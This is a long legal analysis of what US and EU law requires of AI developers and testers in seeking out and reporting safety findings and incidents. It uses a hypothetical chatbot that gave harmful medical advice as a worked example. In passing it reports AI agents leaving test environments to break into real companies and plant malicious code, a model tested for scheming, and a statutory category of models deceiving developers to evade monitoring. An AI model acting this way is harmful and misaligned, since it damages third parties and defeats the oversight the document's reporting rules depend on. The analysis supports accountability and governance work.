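American law requires firms that sell consumer products or medicines to act on safety information from outsiders, and sometimes treats them as knowing things they never tried to find out. These firms therefore have less freedom than Anthropic had in its dealings with METR. The rules are older than today's AI models, and most cover an AI developer only in part or by analogy.

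Suppose a developer pays a testing firm to run 2,000 long conversations between its new chatbot and simulated users. The firm sends back a table of average scores, which look good. The developer has a contractual right to the logs but never requests them. They include 30 conversations in which the chatbot persuaded a user with epilepsy to stop taking their medicine. The developer puts the chatbot on sale. Two months later, a woman writes to customer support that the chatbot gave her brother the same advice, and that he had a seizure and spent three days in hospital. An employee apologises and closes the ticket.

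### Consumer products

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, distributors and retailers of consumer products to "immediately inform" the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) once they have information that reasonably points to a dangerous defect or an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

Under the Commission's interpretation of this duty in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a firm has such information once an employee who should be able to see why it matters has received it. The Commission also treats a firm as knowing whatever it would have learned by taking due care to check complaints, which is known as constructive knowledge. The provision, *Imputed knowledge* in the Code of Federal Regulations, was still in force in February 2026.

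The rules normally allow 5 days for the information to reach the chief executive or the person responsible for reporting, and 10 days to investigate. Once the firm has reportable information, it must tell the Commission within 24 hours. Weekends and holidays don't count, so the process can take a little over three weeks. After the 10 days, the Commission treats the firm as knowing everything a diligent investigation would have found, even if it never investigated.

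In the example, the sister's letter should have prompted the developer to investigate. The rules list information from an independent testing laboratory among the things a firm should evaluate. Since the developer could have obtained the logs with one email, the Commission would probably treat it as knowing what they contained. The case for treating it that way is weaker for the two months before the letter. The rules mention information that a firm "reasonably should have obtained", but they deal much more with following up warnings than with collecting every record a contractor holds.

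The Consumer Product Safety Act covers articles that people use at home, at school or for recreation. A talking toy that runs on the model would qualify, but a chatbot on a website may not. The duty to report starts only when a product is on the market, and it does not bind the testing firm, which neither makes nor sells the chatbot. CPSC staff advise covered firms "when in doubt, report", and those that fail to report face civil or criminal penalties.

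### Medicines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects more of drug companies. *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a company with an approved drug to promptly review all the information it receives about adverse events "from any source, foreign or domestic", including unpublished scientific papers. An event counts even if no one believes the drug caused it.

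If an adverse event is serious and does not appear on the drug's label, the company normally has 15 calendar days to report it. The company must also investigate, and if it can't learn more, it should keep a record of its failed attempts. It needs written procedures for surveillance and for handling the reports it receives. A packer or distributor named on the label may send its reports to the company instead of the FDA, but must do so within 5 days. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the company doesn't keep records and report.

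If the chatbot were a drug, the 15-day reporting period would begin when the letter reached customer support, because a hospital stay makes an event serious. The investigation would obviously include requesting the logs. If the testing firm refused to provide them, the developer would have to record that it had asked. AI developers could usefully adopt this requirement, because the record would show whether a company that lacked information had ever asked for it.

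Drug law is only an analogy, since a general chatbot needs no approval before it goes on sale. Even for drugs, the reporting rule covers information that a company has "obtained or otherwise received" and does not require it to question every laboratory in advance. The FDA's rules for medical devices, which include some medical software, come closer to a duty to ask. A manufacturer must report what it can learn by contacting whoever first reported an event or by testing the device itself.

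### Negligence and warnings after sale

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant usually has to show that the defendant knew of the danger or should have known. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a case about a worker who became ill from asbestos insulation, a federal appeals court held that manufacturers must know what an expert in their field would know and must test their products.

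The duty can continue after a sale. Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of American law that the American Law Institute published in 1998, makes a seller liable for failing to give a warning that a reasonable seller would have given. A reasonable seller would warn if it knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk, can identify people who are probably unaware of the risk, and can reach them with a warning they can act on, provided the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them. The section is binding only in states whose courts have adopted it, and not all have.

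A chatbot's developer can warn people more easily than a toaster company can, because it has a list of accounts and can show every user a message the next time they log in. It is harder to determine what the developer should have known. According to the official commentary on section 10, constant monitoring is too burdensome for most sellers, but a seller with reason to suspect a hidden danger may have to investigate. Prescription drugs are an exception, because courts expect their makers to keep testing and monitoring them after sale.

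The developer in the example therefore probably had no duty under section 10 to look for the logs until the letter arrived. Ordinary negligence law might also apply to the earlier decision to launch. A jury could well find that a careful developer would have read at least the worst conversations from a test it had paid for, because a good average can hide 30 dangerous answers. The brother would still have to prove that reading them would have led to a repair or a warning in time to help him.

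### Are AI models products?

Section 10 applies only to products. So does *strict liability*, which makes a seller pay for the harm a defective product causes even if the seller was careful. In October 2026, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT isn't a product in three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In late November, it asked the court to dismiss amended versions of the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

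*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) comes closest to answering whether product law covers chatbots. A mother sued after her teenage son, who had become attached to a chatbot, killed himself. A federal judge in Florida let her defective-design claim go ahead. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats the decision as rejecting a blanket argument that software falls outside product law, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* considers it still open whether the chatbot was a product. The judge decided only whether the claim could continue, and the parties settled before trial, so the ruling gives later claimants an argument but doesn't resolve the question.

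Claimants can also win without proving there was a product. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, although the court had been unwilling to extend product liability to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. In June the judge upheld the verdict, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the claimant regardless of the content of its posts. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that Meta expects a higher court to overturn the ruling.

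More decisions are likely. The National Law Review reports that a San Francisco court coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI in February 2026. The claimants allege, among other things, that the company rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing. Despite its title, the order, the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), only organises the proceedings. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge let a suit over a killing and suicide proceed alongside the state cases, without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product. No appeals court seems to have answered that question yet.

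OpenAI also argues that it could not have known what the Florida gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In suits over a mass shooting in Canada, it rejects any comparison with psychotherapists, who must warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats, as Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*. One issue in these suits is whether a company must warn people about one of its users. The developer in the epilepsy example would find it harder to claim that it could not have known, because the fault was in its own chatbot and it had a right to the logs.

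### Auditors who must go over management's head

Audit law puts the duty to find out on an outsider, the auditor. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act requires an audit to include procedures for detecting illegal acts that would directly and materially affect the company's accounts. An auditor who finds signs of any illegal act must determine whether one probably occurred. Unless the act is clearly trivial, the auditor must tell management and make sure the board's audit committee knows.

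The auditor must report to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company fails to deal with it, and that failure is serious enough to justify resigning or departing from the standard audit report. The company then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC within another business day, whether or not it resigns.

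Section 10A covers accounting firms that audit companies that have publicly traded securities or have filed to sell shares to the public. A developer preparing a share sale, as Anthropic was in November 2026, would come under the section once it had filed. But a testing firm does not audit the accounts, and dangerous medical advice from a chatbot may not be an illegal act.

If a similar law covered AI testers, the firm in the example would need a procedure for finding dangerous answers, so someone would have to search the logs. The firm would tell the developer's managers and make sure a board committee knew. If they did nothing, the warning would go to the whole board and then to a regulator. The reported terms for METR's embedded evaluators at Anthropic include no such route. Audit law also makes the audit committee, rather than management, responsible for hiring the auditor, and requires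 a confidential channel for employees' complaints about accounting.

The comparison is limited because accountants can look up the law to decide whether an act was illegal, whereas AI testers often disagree about how serious a finding is and may change their minds, as Apollo did about Claude Opus 4. A duty to report to a regulator would therefore suit clear events, such as a break-in, better than a worrying pattern in a model's behaviour.

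| Rule | What starts the duty | Time allowed | Does it cover the developer in the example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product Safety Act, section 15(b) | Signs of a dangerous defect or risk | Usually up to 10 working days to investigate, then 24 hours | Doubtful for a website; probably yes for a toy |
| Drug safety reporting | A serious event that is not on the label | 15 calendar days | No |
| Negligence | A danger that a careful firm would foresee | Whatever is reasonable | Probably |
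| Restatement, section 10 | A substantial risk the seller knows or should know of | Whatever is reasonable | Only if a court adopts the rule and treats the chatbot as a product |
| Securities Exchange Act, section 10A | An auditor finds signs of an illegal act | One business day for notice to the SEC | No, but it may cover the auditor of its accounts |

### The argument for a general duty to ask

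None of these laws requires a firm to ask all outsiders what they know. Directors' duty of oversight doesn't either, because directors breach it only through bad faith. The argument for a general duty to ask rests on three premises: the developer can act on the answer, asking takes little effort, and other people rely on the developer.

The first premise is mostly true. A testing firm can raise an alarm, but only the developer can retrain the model, delay its release or warn every user. With an open-weight model, the developer may only be able to warn people who already have a copy.

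The burden of asking depends on what the developer asks for. Judge Learned Hand offered a way to weigh such a burden in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden, *B*, is smaller than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L* (*B* < *P* × *L*).

Suppose requesting and searching the epilepsy logs would cost $20,000, and the harm they could help prevent would total $10 million. If the search has a 1 in 200 chance of preventing that harm, its expected benefit is $50,000 and the developer should request the logs. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected benefit is only $10,000 and the search isn't worth the money. The developer can't know the true chance beforehand, but a complaint like the sister's raises it a great deal. This helps explain why product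 law requires firms to investigate after a warning but not to search constantly.

The third premise needs some revision, because the argument works better if it depends on other people's inability to protect themselves, whether or not they trust the developer. Users and businesses rely on a developer's published test results and can't read the logs behind them. But the companies that Gemini broke into were not relying on Google's safety testing and may never have heard of it. They deserved protection because they could not protect themselves from a test they didn't know about.

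With that change, the argument supports a limited duty to ask. Before a release, a developer should ask every tester it has hired whether the logs contain anything dangerous that the results leave out, and whether any settings were wrong. It should ask again after a complaint, or after a similar failure elsewhere, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The argument does not support questioning every independent researcher, because each extra enquiry costs money and is less likely to find anything.

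The developer should also specifically ask the tester to search its logs, because a tester that has never read them can truthfully answer that it knows of no problem.

### Would asking create evidence for lawsuits?

A developer's lawyers may still advise it not to ask for the testing firm's logs. Logs the developer has never received are evidence of at most what it could have known, but once it receives them, they are evidence of what it knew and when. This can increase what the developer owes if it loses a case, because many states reserve *punitive damages*, extra money meant to punish, for defendants who consciously ignored a danger.

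Developers have reason to worry about lawsuits. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that the company had suppressed internal warnings (National Law Review, *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability*, 2026). Eight more states announced suits against OpenAI on a single day in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

But a company that avoids asking for safety findings can create evidence against itself. Florida also alleges that Altman cut short the safety testing of GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*. The National Law Review article advises developers to keep thorough records of red-teaming as their first line of defence. A developer that never asked its testers for their findings has no such record to show a jury.

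Under the doctrine of constructive knowledge, a court may treat a developer as knowing what was in a testing firm's logs even if the developer never asked for them. This removes only part of the advantage of ignorance. The claimant still has to discover that the logs exist, get them from the testing firm, and persuade a jury that a careful developer would have asked for them. Punitive damages usually require more than showing that the developer should have known.

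A developer also gains less from ignorance if it can fix what it finds. If it can repair a flaw within a week, asking for the findings prevents injuries and therefore lawsuits. Flaws in AI models are often harder to remove. Suppose the developer reads the epilepsy logs and retrains the chatbot, reducing the advice from 30 conversations in 2,000 to 5. Users are much safer, but if the developer launches, its records will prove that it knew about the remaining risk. The objection is most convincing for partial repairs like this one.

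Nobody seems to have measured how often fear of lawsuits stops developers from asking outside evaluators for their findings. If the fear is common, a legal duty to ask would reduce it somewhat, because failing to ask would itself be a breach.

### Testing through lawyers

A developer might try to keep results out of court by having its lawyers hire the testers. In the United States, *attorney-client privilege* protects confidential communications to obtain legal advice, and the *work-product* rule protects many documents that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court made clear for privilege in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Even if a lawyer's letter about the epilepsy tests stayed secret, a claimant could ask what the chatbot had told the simulated users.

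Routine testing is also unlikely to qualify. In the Capital One case, the bank's lawyers had arranged for a consultant's report on the data breach, but the court found that the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. A developer that tests every model before release would face the same difficulty.

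Secrecy also harms safety, because a company has to limit who reads a report to keep it privileged, and may hesitate to send it to engineers, other developers or a government institute. A better arrangement is to let lawyers write confidential advice about the company's liability while the test results go through ordinary channels to everyone who can use them.

### Protection for those who report

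Existing law gives some protection to companies that report. Under the product safety rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, a firm can report a possible defect while denying that one exists, and the Commission doesn't routinely publish the report before its staff have made a preliminary judgement of the hazard. The Code's drug rules also let a company deny that its report is an admission. Section 10A protects auditors from private suits over what they tell the SEC. A similar rule for AI testers would matter to small firms, which could not easily afford to defend a lawsuit from a large developer.

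Aviation law goes further by barring courts from admitting the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, though claimants can still use the investigators' factual findings. Congress could treat AI incident reports the same way, which would fit the Frontier Model Forum's wish to protect companies that share warnings. Under such a rule, the injured brother could still use the logs to prove what the chatbot did, but not the developer's later report on the causes.

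Individuals need a different kind of protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would forbid retaliation against employees and contractors who report certain AI dangers or violations. It could help an engineer who found the epilepsy conversations and feared for her job. It would not shield the developer from the brother's claim, and a law that did would remove one of the developer's main reasons to fix the chatbot. Protection for companies should therefore cover asking and the report itself, but not a decision to leave a known danger in place.

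## What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act was written for AI, whereas American product law may not cover a chatbot on a website. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to a regulator. A voluntary code adds deadlines, protection for outside evaluators and a duty to look for incidents that other people have noticed. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that gets out of a test, as Google's Gemini did in May 2026.

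### The duty to report

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) applies to developers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, roughly the most advanced models, whose effects could spread widely through the EU market. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks and protect the models from intruders. They must also track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. These duties fall only on developers, so Article 55 did not require Irregular to report anything to the AI Office.

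DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a *serious incident*: an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

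DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The Commission has drafted guidance on a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the draft does not deal with Article 55. Under the draft, a breach of fundamental rights counts as a serious incident only if it is significant and on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. A developer might argue for the same limit under Article 55, but can't rely on it.

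The definition doesn't mention hacking. A break-in therefore counts only if it leads to one of the four results.

### Access and protection for evaluators

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments, most of them divided into numbered measures.

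Measure 3.5 requires developers to monitor their models after release. It suggests anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, bug bounties and regular talks with the people affected. Developers must take these suggestions into account but can choose other methods, so Google doesn't break the Code merely by leaving jailbreaks out of its bug bounty.

The measure is stricter about evaluators. A developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version, that version's private reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. It must also publish its criteria for choosing them. Evaluators are independent only if they do not depend financially on the developer and are free to reach their own conclusions. A testing firm that depends on one developer's fees for its income would probably not qualify, but it is unclear whether a single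 paid contract would disqualify a firm.

Developers may not retaliate against these evaluators by taking them to court or cutting off their access. These are the two protections in the safe harbour that researchers proposed in 2024. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of a finding. A longer delay is allowed if it is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk.

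This is far more generous than the secrecy terms of the paid bounties. But the protection seems to cover only evaluators whom the developer has accepted. A researcher who finds a jailbreak with an ordinary account, as Rich Barton-Cooper did with xAI's model, may not be protected. The exception would also probably let a developer delay publication of a working biological jailbreak.

### Outside testing before release

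Appendix 3.5 of the chapter requires outside evaluation before a model goes on the market, with two exceptions. One covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that meets the Code's conditions. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from trivial differences, and the developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm, so a new flagship model will rarely qualify.

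The other exception applies if the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't appoint one. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer may then go ahead without outside testing, but has to treat its absence as an extra source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Developers may well need this exception, because so few organisations can test models for hacking. It could also become an easy excuse if the AI Office doesn't check how hard developers searched.

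The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Irregular usually ran its simulations in two or three days, although the Code's figure also includes time to design the tests and analyse the results.

The AI Office receives much of what evaluators find. Measure 7.3 requires the developer to send the AI Office all evaluation results that help to explain the risks, and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Measure 7.4 also requires it to send any available reports by outside evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. A developer with a strict confidentiality agreement might therefore be able to send its own account of a test without the evaluator's report.

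A rule in Appendix 3.5 could make break-ins harder to find because it forbids developers to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's test runs without the evaluator's express permission. The rule protects the test questions, but Anthropic discovered the breaches at Irregular by searching its transcripts of such runs. Contracts should therefore give the developer permission to search the records for incidents, since otherwise only the evaluator can do so.

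### The duty to look for incidents

Measure 9.1 explicitly requires developers to ask for information about serious incidents. They must review sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs of these incidents. This goes further than the duty on American drug companies, which must review reports they receive from any source. Developers must also tell users, businesses that build on the model and other third parties which channels they can use to report incidents to the developer or the authorities.

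Such a search could have helped OpenAI in July 2026. A developer reading Hugging Face's announcement with Measure 9.1 in mind would have asked whether the attacking agent was one of its own.

Measure 9.1 would have done less in the Irregular case. Nobody had noticed those break-ins by June, so no newspaper or database could have mentioned them. The measure does not specifically require developers to question the firms they hire or to have those firms search their own logs, where the evidence was. Its duty to help third parties is also limited, since developers need to publicise direct reporting channels only "if available".

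Outsiders can approach the AI Office too, but their options are limited. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the general complaints tool excludes the duties in Articles 53 to 55. Businesses that build on a model can complain about those duties through a separate channel. People who work with a developer, including contractors, can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool, so an engineer at a testing firm could probably use it. Sinan Can Demir, the student who caught UK AISI's agent, would not fit either group.

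### Deadlines

Measure 9.3 sets deadlines that depend on the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

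The reporting deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. They also apply if the developer only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. The first report may be incomplete, as long as the developer records what it does not yet know. Updates are due at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

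Unlike American product safety law, the Code does not treat a firm as knowing what a careful investigation would have revealed. A developer that never looked for incidents would breach Measure 9.1, but it would have more time to report an incident than a careful developer, because the five days begin only when the developer finds out about it.

The signatories recognise that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* expresses less confidence that this assurance will hold in practice. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, according to MLex (2025).

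### Who is bound, and what the Commission has done

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories of the Code. xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign any part of the Code.

Meta still has to obey the Act, so it must report serious incidents without undue delay, though it has not agreed to do so within a fixed number of days. Under the second paragraph of Article 55, developers that have not signed the Code must show the Commission other adequate means of complying. For developers that have signed, Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

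The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model itself, order changes and impose fines. Help Net Security gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web says a company can be fined simply for refusing a request for information or blocking an evaluation.

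OpenAI and Anthropic went to the Commission before these powers began. An official said on 31 July that both had reported their incidents before the public heard of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If the five-day limit applied, OpenAI met it, since it traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July and told the public the next day. Anthropic found its incidents on 24 July, so its five days would have ended on 29 July. It published on 30 July, so its report to the Commission may have been on time or a day late.

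The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq reports that one set covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, and a second asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) says instead that the answers from more than 30 companies were about safety. Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably right.

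Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that in October Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had asked both companies about the incidents. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI e Anthropic nel mirino UE* cautions that the Commission has not officially announced a proceeding. Neither company seems to have been fined so far.

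### Was Google required to report?

Whether Google had to tell the AI Office about Gemini's three break-ins depends first on whether they were serious incidents.

The best argument that they were is Measure 9.3, which sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and explicitly includes cyberattacks. If Gemini accessed personal data, the break-ins may also have breached EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right.

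Google can reply that the Code sets a deadline for such breaches without making every breach a serious incident. The Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definition, which requires one of the four results, and Google says the companies suffered no harm. On the known facts, Google's argument is stronger, but outsiders can't check those facts.

Even if Google is right, the break-ins look like what the Code calls *near misses*, situations that could have become serious incidents but did not. A near miss does not require its own report. But if it materially undermines the developer's case that a model's risks are acceptable, Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update its safety report on the model, and the AI Office must receive the update within five business days of its approval.

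The Act may also not apply because the break-ins happened during a test. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some legal experts told Punto Informatico that models still under test are therefore outside the Act. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Gemini ended up attacking real companies. Google could argue that "real-world conditions" means deliberate trials outside the laboratory, which nobody at Irregular had intended.

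A Commission official took a middle position, telling Punto Informatico that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This reading fits the likely purpose of the exemption, which is to leave research alone, because a company that a model has broken into is not part of the research. However, the Act's wording supports it less clearly. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that even OpenAI had to report. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, think it did, but warn that the Act may not cover future incidents.

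The Code supports the Commission on this point. Its signatories, including Google, agreed to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which under the Code includes development before release. But the Code is a way to show compliance with the Act, so it probably can't create a duty where the Act grants an exemption.

Much also depends on which Gemini model was involved, and Google has said only that it was not its latest. If customers were using that version in May, the exemption for testing before release would not apply. If Google released it between May and late July, the model was on the market by the time Google learned of the break-ins, and the duty to track incidents arguably covered what the model did before its release. The official's test would still require an effect on the EU market, which nobody can check without knowing who the three companies are.

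If the duty did apply, the reporting period would have started in late July, when Irregular told Google. It could have started in May only if Google already knew then, and there is no sign that it did. Google might say that it needed time to confirm the warning, but a warning from the firm that ran the tests would normally be enough for reasonable suspicion. If the warning came on 30 July, for example, a report on a serious cybersecurity breach would have been due by 4 August. If the only harm was a breach of data protection rules, the report would have been due by 14 August.

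Google may have met either deadline. It notified some authorities, but it is unclear which ones or when. The Code requires developers to report incidents to regulators, not the public, so Google's public silence until 18 September would not by itself have broken the Code. Google says it warned the companies its model had attacked, though the Code's commitment on incident reporting does not require this.

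## What US state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the state. But California and New York define an incident so narrowly that neither law would have required Google to report Gemini's break-ins. Illinois also requires an outside audit every year.

### What California counts as an incident

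California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Some duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

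- someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury
- harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

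A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by evading control, or by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight. Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed.

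Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee counted the 15 days from the incident, but the enacted text counts them from discovery. A developer that overlooks an incident in January and discovers it in August has 15 days from the August discovery to report it. SB 53 does not treat developers as knowing what a careful search would have revealed, and it does not require them to ask their testers for findings.

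The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no penalty under this provision.

Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office. They must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A victim may not have all this information. For example, Sinan Can Demir, who caught UK AISI's agent planting malicious code, thought he was dealing with a human hacker. The Office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

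Developers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Legislature and the Governor will receive an annual summary without company names, starting in January 2027. If a developer's model has attacked a company, SB 53 does not require the developer to warn that company.

### Outside evaluators under SB 53

California does not require developers to hire outside evaluators. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and test its safeguards. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It can do this in a system card.

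SB 53 requires less than some developers already publish. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 quoted Apollo's advice against deploying an early version. Under SB 53, Anthropic might have needed to say only that Apollo had tested that version for scheming. It would have had to include Apollo's results only if the tests counted as assessments under its own framework, and then only in its own summary.

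The framework could matter more, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company promised in its framework to have every hired tester search its logs for break-ins, California could enforce that promise. The company would then have a legal duty to ask for the search, even though SB 53 doesn't itself require one. But developers have a reason to promise little, and they can weaken a framework later if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

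Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe each redaction and the reason for it as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted original for five years. This rule covers documents that a developer publishes to comply with SB 53. It does not cover an evaluator's own report, such as METR's November assessment of Anthropic, although the same information could have helped that report's readers.

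### Whistleblowers and outside testers

SB 53 protects *covered employees*, whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A developer may not punish them for doing so or use a contract to prevent it.

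Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors every quarter. OpenAI's board could have learned more about GPT-4 through such a channel in 2022, but Nathan Labenz could not have used it because he was an unpaid outsider.

In July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described an earlier version of SB 53 as protecting "employees and contractors", but the Legislature later dropped the contractors. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* confirms that the law does not protect contractors or evaluation providers, although developers often use contractors for red-teaming.

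A contractor who works full-time for one developer on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. The National Law Review also notes that California defines "employee" broadly and can hold two companies responsible as joint employers. Neither argument would help a firm like Irregular or a red-teamer who works a few hours a week.

An outside tester can still use the public reporting channel, but SB 53 does not override the tester's confidentiality agreement. The developer could sue the tester or stop hiring them. Even for employees, the deterrent against retaliation is modest. The Institute for Law & AI puts the fine at up to $10,000 per violation, though the employee can also sue for damages. It also notes that an employee who expects a lawful activity to kill 49 people has not identified a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

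### New York's clock

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. Developers will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) defines a critical safety incident by the same four categories as California's law, in the same words.

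New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when it determines that the incident has occurred or from "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has. The 72 hours can therefore start before the developer reaches a conclusion, but not on the basis of facts it has never learned.

Suppose three developers each hold a transcript that shows a critical safety incident. At the first, an engineer reads it and reports an incident to her managers. At the second, an engineer reads it and marks it for further study. At the third, nobody opens the file. The first two developers have 72 hours to report the incident because both have learned the facts. The third has no deadline until someone reads the transcript, even if leaving it unread was careless. The federal product safety rules would apply to the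 third developer once it had a warning that should have made it investigate.

The act does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. This could matter in a case like the attack on Hugging Face, where some of OpenAI's staff knew things that the leaders in charge of incident response did not. If a company were treated as knowing something only once its leaders knew it, slow internal reporting would delay the deadline.

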